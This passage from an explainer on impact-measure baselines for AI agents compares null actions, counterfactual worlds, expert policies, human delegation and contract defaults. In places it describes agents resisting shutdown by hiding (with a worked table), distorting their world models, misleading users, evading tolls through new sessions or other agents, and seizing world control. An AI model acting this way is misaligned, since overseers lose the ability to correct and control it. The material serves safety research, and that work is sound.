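The problem is worst when the world is sensitive to ordinary actions such as moving. Lindner and colleagues are less worried about sensitivity to unusual actions such as firing a weapon, because penalizing those rarely interferes with normal work.

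Describing the world in less detail can help, because it removes differences that nobody cares about. But Lindner and colleagues note that chaos also affects large features such as the weather, and that an advanced system may benefit from changing its own description of the world. The designer would then lose control over the level of detail.

RR and AUP are partly protected because they measure what the agent can still do, which a shift in the wind usually doesn't change. The SafeLife results partly support this, since the AUP agents there did not fall back on doing nothing. But SafeLife is far simpler than the real world, and those agents used learned estimates instead of predicting each future exactly.

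More capable agents may have less of this protection. Lindner and colleagues expect that the incentive to do nothing will grow as agents get better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions. Making agents worse at prediction isn't a good remedy, because an agent needs to predict side effects to avoid them.

The difficulty grows over time if the baseline assumes the agent has done nothing from the start. Krakovna told AXRP that when an agent acts continuously, the world in which it never acted grows less like the actual one, and so becomes a less relevant comparison.

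Krakovna said that if the penalty ignores chaotic effects, an agent could deliberately use them to have a large impact. But penalizing them creates strange incentives too. Krakovna would prefer agents not to cause such effects, even beneficial ones, because people could not understand why the agent was acting as it did. However, Krakovna has no good definition of which effects should count.

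## What could take the place of the null action?

Most proposals keep the penalty and change what it compares the agent with. A replacement for the null action should be well defined and safe in every state the agent can reach. The agent shouldn't be able to lower its penalty by manipulating the baseline, and designers shouldn't have to judge case by case what ought to happen. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (2020, posting on LessWrong as Vika) says that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment, which impact measures try to avoid.

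### A world without the agent

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the actual world with one in which the AI never turned on. To give that other world a definite probability, they start the AI with a signal that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty R measures how much the world given that the signal gets through (X) differs from the world given that it doesn't (¬X). They cap the task reward but not R, so an enormous gain on the task can't offset an enormous impact.

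The gas blocks the signal without any action by the agent, so the designer doesn't have to find a null action among the agent's commands. The blockage also has a small but nonzero probability, which avoids the 0/0 that arises when an agent is certain it won't take an action.

This baseline works when an AI takes over a car from a human driver. Without the AI, the human would have kept driving, so the baseline is a normal journey instead of a crash.

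The difficulties grow with time. Because the comparison runs from the start, the agent has a reason to offset its past effects. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes may cause severe harm, since people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

The agent also can't observe what the world would be like without the agent, so it has to estimate this from its own model. Naiff and Goel point out that this gives the agent an incentive to distort the model until its actions look harmless. They think this incentive is stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because changing the model can also help the agent achieve goals in the real world. The same problem affects any baseline the agent estimates for itself.

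### Another policy as the default

Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a policy they know to be safe, such as "follow the road" for a car. In the earlier example of the winding road, the coffee and the car are each worth 10 after careful steering. With careful steering as the baseline, it has a penalty of 0, and spilling the coffee has a penalty of 10, or 0.5 after dividing by 20. The agent preferred to spill the coffee when the baseline was ∅, but it no longer does.

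A policy that is safe everywhere is hard to write. Krakovna's 2020 post describes a car on a straight road that keeps a constant speed unless the agent intervenes. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. If the agent does nothing, the car stays on the road and runs the pedestrian over. The same would happen under a policy that only followed the road.

As with the open door, a stepwise comparison with such a policy would give the agent no reason to brake once the car is moving. The experts would therefore need to write rules for red lights, ice, roadworks and ambulances. Lindner and colleagues say that designing such a policy can take a lot of time and isn't always feasible. They call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

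In a comment on the same post, Turner proposed instead training a "dumber" policy to supply the baseline action in each state. AUP would then improve on that policy. Turner thought this would help encode what should normally happen.

A trained default policy produces an action in every state, but that action may be dangerous in states unlike those the policy trained on. Training it also requires a reward function, and designers use impact measures because reward functions leave things out. The agent can't rewrite the default policy if the designers have frozen it, but the agent could still steer into a state where that policy would do damage, and then do the same damage without a penalty.

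As Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, developers already use a related penalty in training to keep leading language models close to a "base policy" that only predicts text. This penalty compares the model's choices with those of the base policy, so it doesn't measure impact on the world. The paper also shows that the penalty stops being reliable for an advanced agent if the base policy is a predictive model of some trusted policy, and this weakness matters for any learned default.

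A predictor that is unsure what the trusted policy would do must assign some probability to actions the policy would never take, and the agent can choose those actions. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model and found evidence that the result is plausibly relevant in practice, although they thought the systems of the time were too weak to show the exact failure. They propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", which also rules out actions that the trusted policy might not take.

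### The state before the action

A simpler option is to compare the state after each action with the state just before it. This needs no default policy and no simulation of what would have happened otherwise. A commenter on Krakovna's post suggested it for the car, because killing the pedestrian changes the current state more than braking does.

Turner liked this baseline but objected that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. In a constructed example, people are about to switch the agent off, and it can let them or hide. An auxiliary goal is worth 250 while the agent can stay on, and 0 once it is off.

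| Penalty compared with | Agent lets people switch it off | Agent hides |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 250 |
| The state before the action | 250 | 0 |

With ∅, the shutdown is part of the baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty for accepting it. With the previous state as the baseline, the shutdown counts as a large change, even though people cause it. For the same reason, an agent with this baseline would interfere with a clock or a conveyor belt. The previous state passes the tests of definition, manipulation and human judgement, but it gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, which is one of the things impact measures should prevent.

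### What people expected the agent to do

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested another baseline in an online exchange with Krakovna about what people mean by impact. It compares what someone does with what others expected them to do. If a stranger steps on your foot, this baseline matches the stepwise one, because you expected the stranger to do nothing to you.

Shah objected that the stepwise inaction baseline compares ordinary traffic with a world where the other drivers have fallen comatose. That world is full of accidents and traffic jams, so every driver who keeps driving normally has a huge impact on you. If the baseline is instead what you expected to happen, normal driving has almost no impact, and a driver who fell comatose would have a large one.

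Krakovna replied that an inaction baseline could start earlier, so that the other drivers never left their garages. Shah answered that the roads in the baseline would then always be empty, and you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 mph. A person also has no equivalent of the start of a training episode, so it is unclear where their baseline should start.

Krakovna's other reply was that expectations are counterfactuals too, because someone has to model what would have happened if the world had unfolded as expected. This requires a lot of subjective information from people, and there may be no correct answer when a person is undecided about what to expect. Shah agreed that there was no clear way to put the idea into code, and suggested that there may be no natural baseline.

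Shah used expectations to explain what people call impact, and had no strong view on which baseline would best prevent catastrophes. A penalty for departing from expectations would be easy to manipulate. An agent could announce that it was going to break a vase, and breaking it would then be expected and go unpenalized.

Naiff and Goel suggest using human opinion more directly, by having people rate how much impact outcomes have and training the model on their ratings. Designers then wouldn't have to define impact themselves. But Naiff and Goel warn that the model might learn to exploit errors in the check learned from these ratings.

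### Comparing probabilities

Chaos is a problem for measures that compare two particular futures. Lindner and colleagues, building on Armstrong and Levinstein, suggest comparing probabilities instead. The measure would calculate how likely each state is given the agent's actions and given the baseline's actions. Both calculations average over disturbances that the agent didn't cause.

Suppose the chance of rain on a given day next month is 30%. The agent's movements don't change that chance, but they disturb the air enough that the actual future and the baseline future have unrelated weather. It then rains in only one of the two futures 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), so a direct comparison would often show a difference. Comparing the probabilities shows none, because the chance is 30% in both cases. If the agent seeded clouds and raised the chance to 60%, comparing the probabilities would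 show a difference of 0.3.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe each possible world w by a list V_w of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of their penalty is the largest change in the probability of any such description:

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates R. If there are enough variables, an AI should find it hard to gain power without disturbing some of them. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to whatever values it wanted, so the penalty has to stop it before then.

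They also note that the method works better when the AI can't predict an effect precisely, because the two probabilities are then closer together. The method would therefore help less with chaotic effects on the weather if the AI could predict the weather well.

Comparing probabilities doesn't make a dangerous baseline safe, so the method still needs a suitable one. If ∅ leads to a crash 99% of the time and careful driving leads to one 1% of the time, the difference is 0.98, and the agent gets a large penalty for not crashing. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact measure that had implemented the method.

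### Handing control to a human

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* discusses a 2021 proposal by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy in which the agent can either act or delegate to the human at every step. The baseline is the expected performance of an agent that always delegates.

Kosoy uses this baseline as a constraint. The AI should not act in ways that the user would expect to make things worse than if the user handled them alone. This limits harm without penalizing impact, because a large change is acceptable if the user would expect it to be an improvement. The AI can always meet the constraint by delegating everything to the user.

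On a winding road, a human driver is a much better default than ∅. But delegation only works if a human is available, can react in time and knows how to do the task. The AI could also mislead the user or corrupt the user's reports about how the task is going. Kosoy counts such corruption as failing the task, and sketches a way to keep it rare. For short periods, the AI samples at random from the most promising fraction φ of the actions the user might have taken. If the user alone would cause corruption with probability ε, the AI causes it with probability at most ε/φ. If ε is 0.1% and φ is 5%, the limit is 2%.

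To involve humans less often, Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask the designer for feedback, instead of directly lowering its reward. This might help when a positive task reward conflicts with the penalty. But the agent would still need a baseline to calculate the penalty, and a bad baseline would make it ask at the wrong times.

### Baselines that only judge performance

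Some recent work uses a baseline to judge an agent's performance, not to penalize its impact. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) uses an uninformed policy as its baseline. Such a policy contains no information about the environment or what the designer wants, such as an untrained neural network with random weights. A humanoid robot controlled by that network would probably fall over and lie there.

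Marklund and colleagues call this level of performance "useless but benign". Their main example is a coding agent for an electricity grid. They argue that random actions would be harmless there because even getting a code change accepted takes considerable competence. That is plausible when the agent starts from rest and people check its work. It is less plausible for a car in motion, where random steering is no safer than ∅.

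*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a November 2026 paper by the same three researchers, argues against using uniformly random actions as the reference, because in some environments such actions could radically change the world and do great harm. The paper instead uses the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Its model gives the world without an agent its own transition probabilities, so no action has to stand for the agent's absence.

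The paper calculates this value for a 48-by-48 gridworld in which, without the agent, people gradually move the world towards the state they want. The no-agent value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state the world is already in and 3.7 from the improvements people go on to make. The paper defines the degree of catastrophe as how far an agent's performance falls from the no-agent value towards 0, the average value of a history unrelated to what people want. An agent that achieves 3.9 has therefore undone half of what people gain from their own efforts.

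The paper contrasts this use with research on side effects, where the baseline constrains what the agent does. A baseline used only for judging doesn't have to be recalculated at every state the agent reaches, and the agent gains nothing by manipulating it unless the result feeds back into its reward. But such a baseline doesn't by itself prevent side effects.

### A default fixed by contract

Overman and Bayati had to choose a baseline action state by state in their text games. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (May 2026) has people make these choices in advance and write them into an insurance contract. The default for "send email" is "save draft", and the default for "pay invoice" is to draft the payment for approval. The default for deleting a database table is to log the proposed change without making it.

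The agent's charge for an action a with default a⁰ is

toll = max(ρ(loss after a) − ρ(loss after a⁰), 0)

where ρ is a measure of risk. Both losses assume that the agent follows the same fixed policy afterwards, instead of doing nothing as in an inaction rollout.

The toll works like an impact penalty with a cap on its total. Before each action, the system compares a cautious estimate of the toll with what remains of the agent's budget. If the estimate is too high, the system blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a human. If the estimates are high enough with a given probability, the true tolls add up to no more than the budget with at least that probability.

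Fixing the defaults in advance stops the agent's operator from choosing a convenient one after seeing the toll. The agent also can't reduce the total toll by splitting a large action into smaller ones if they all fall within the same unit of account, such as one company's payments in one currency over a set period. According to the paper, opening new sessions or acting through another agent could still evade the toll unless the contract covers those cases.

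The method suits office software, where many actions have a milder version that people can list beforehand. It suits driving less well, because a car halfway round a bend has no equivalent of saving a draft. The default can also do harm, for example if the unsent email is an urgent warning to a hospital, but its toll is still zero, like the penalty for ∅ in AUP. The paper doesn't claim that tolls make outcomes safer overall, and notes that an agent without a less risky substitute may refuse to act.

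Apart from the world without the agent, the safer defaults in the table all need people to specify them or to take over.

| Baseline | Defined in every state? | Safe there? | How could the agent manipulate it? | Human judgement | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World without the agent | Yes, if the agent can model it | As safe as life without the agent | Distort its own world model | Little | Penalty; in 2026, judging performance |
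| Experts' safe policy | Only where its rules apply | Where the experts foresaw the danger | Steer into gaps in the rules | A lot | Penalty |
| Simpler trained policy | Yes | In familiar states | Steer into the policy's mistakes | Some, in training | Penalty |
| State before the action | Yes | No, it rewards avoiding shutdown | No obvious way | Almost none | Penalty |
| What people expected | No | If people expect safe behaviour | Change what people expect | A lot | Explaining what people call impact |
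| Deferring to a human | Where a human can take over | As safe as the human | Mislead the human | A lot | Constraint |
| Uninformed policy | Yes | Not in a moving car | No reason to | Almost none | Judging performance |
| Default fixed by contract | Where a milder action exists | Usually, in office software | Act outside the unit of account | A lot, in advance | Charge that works like a penalty |
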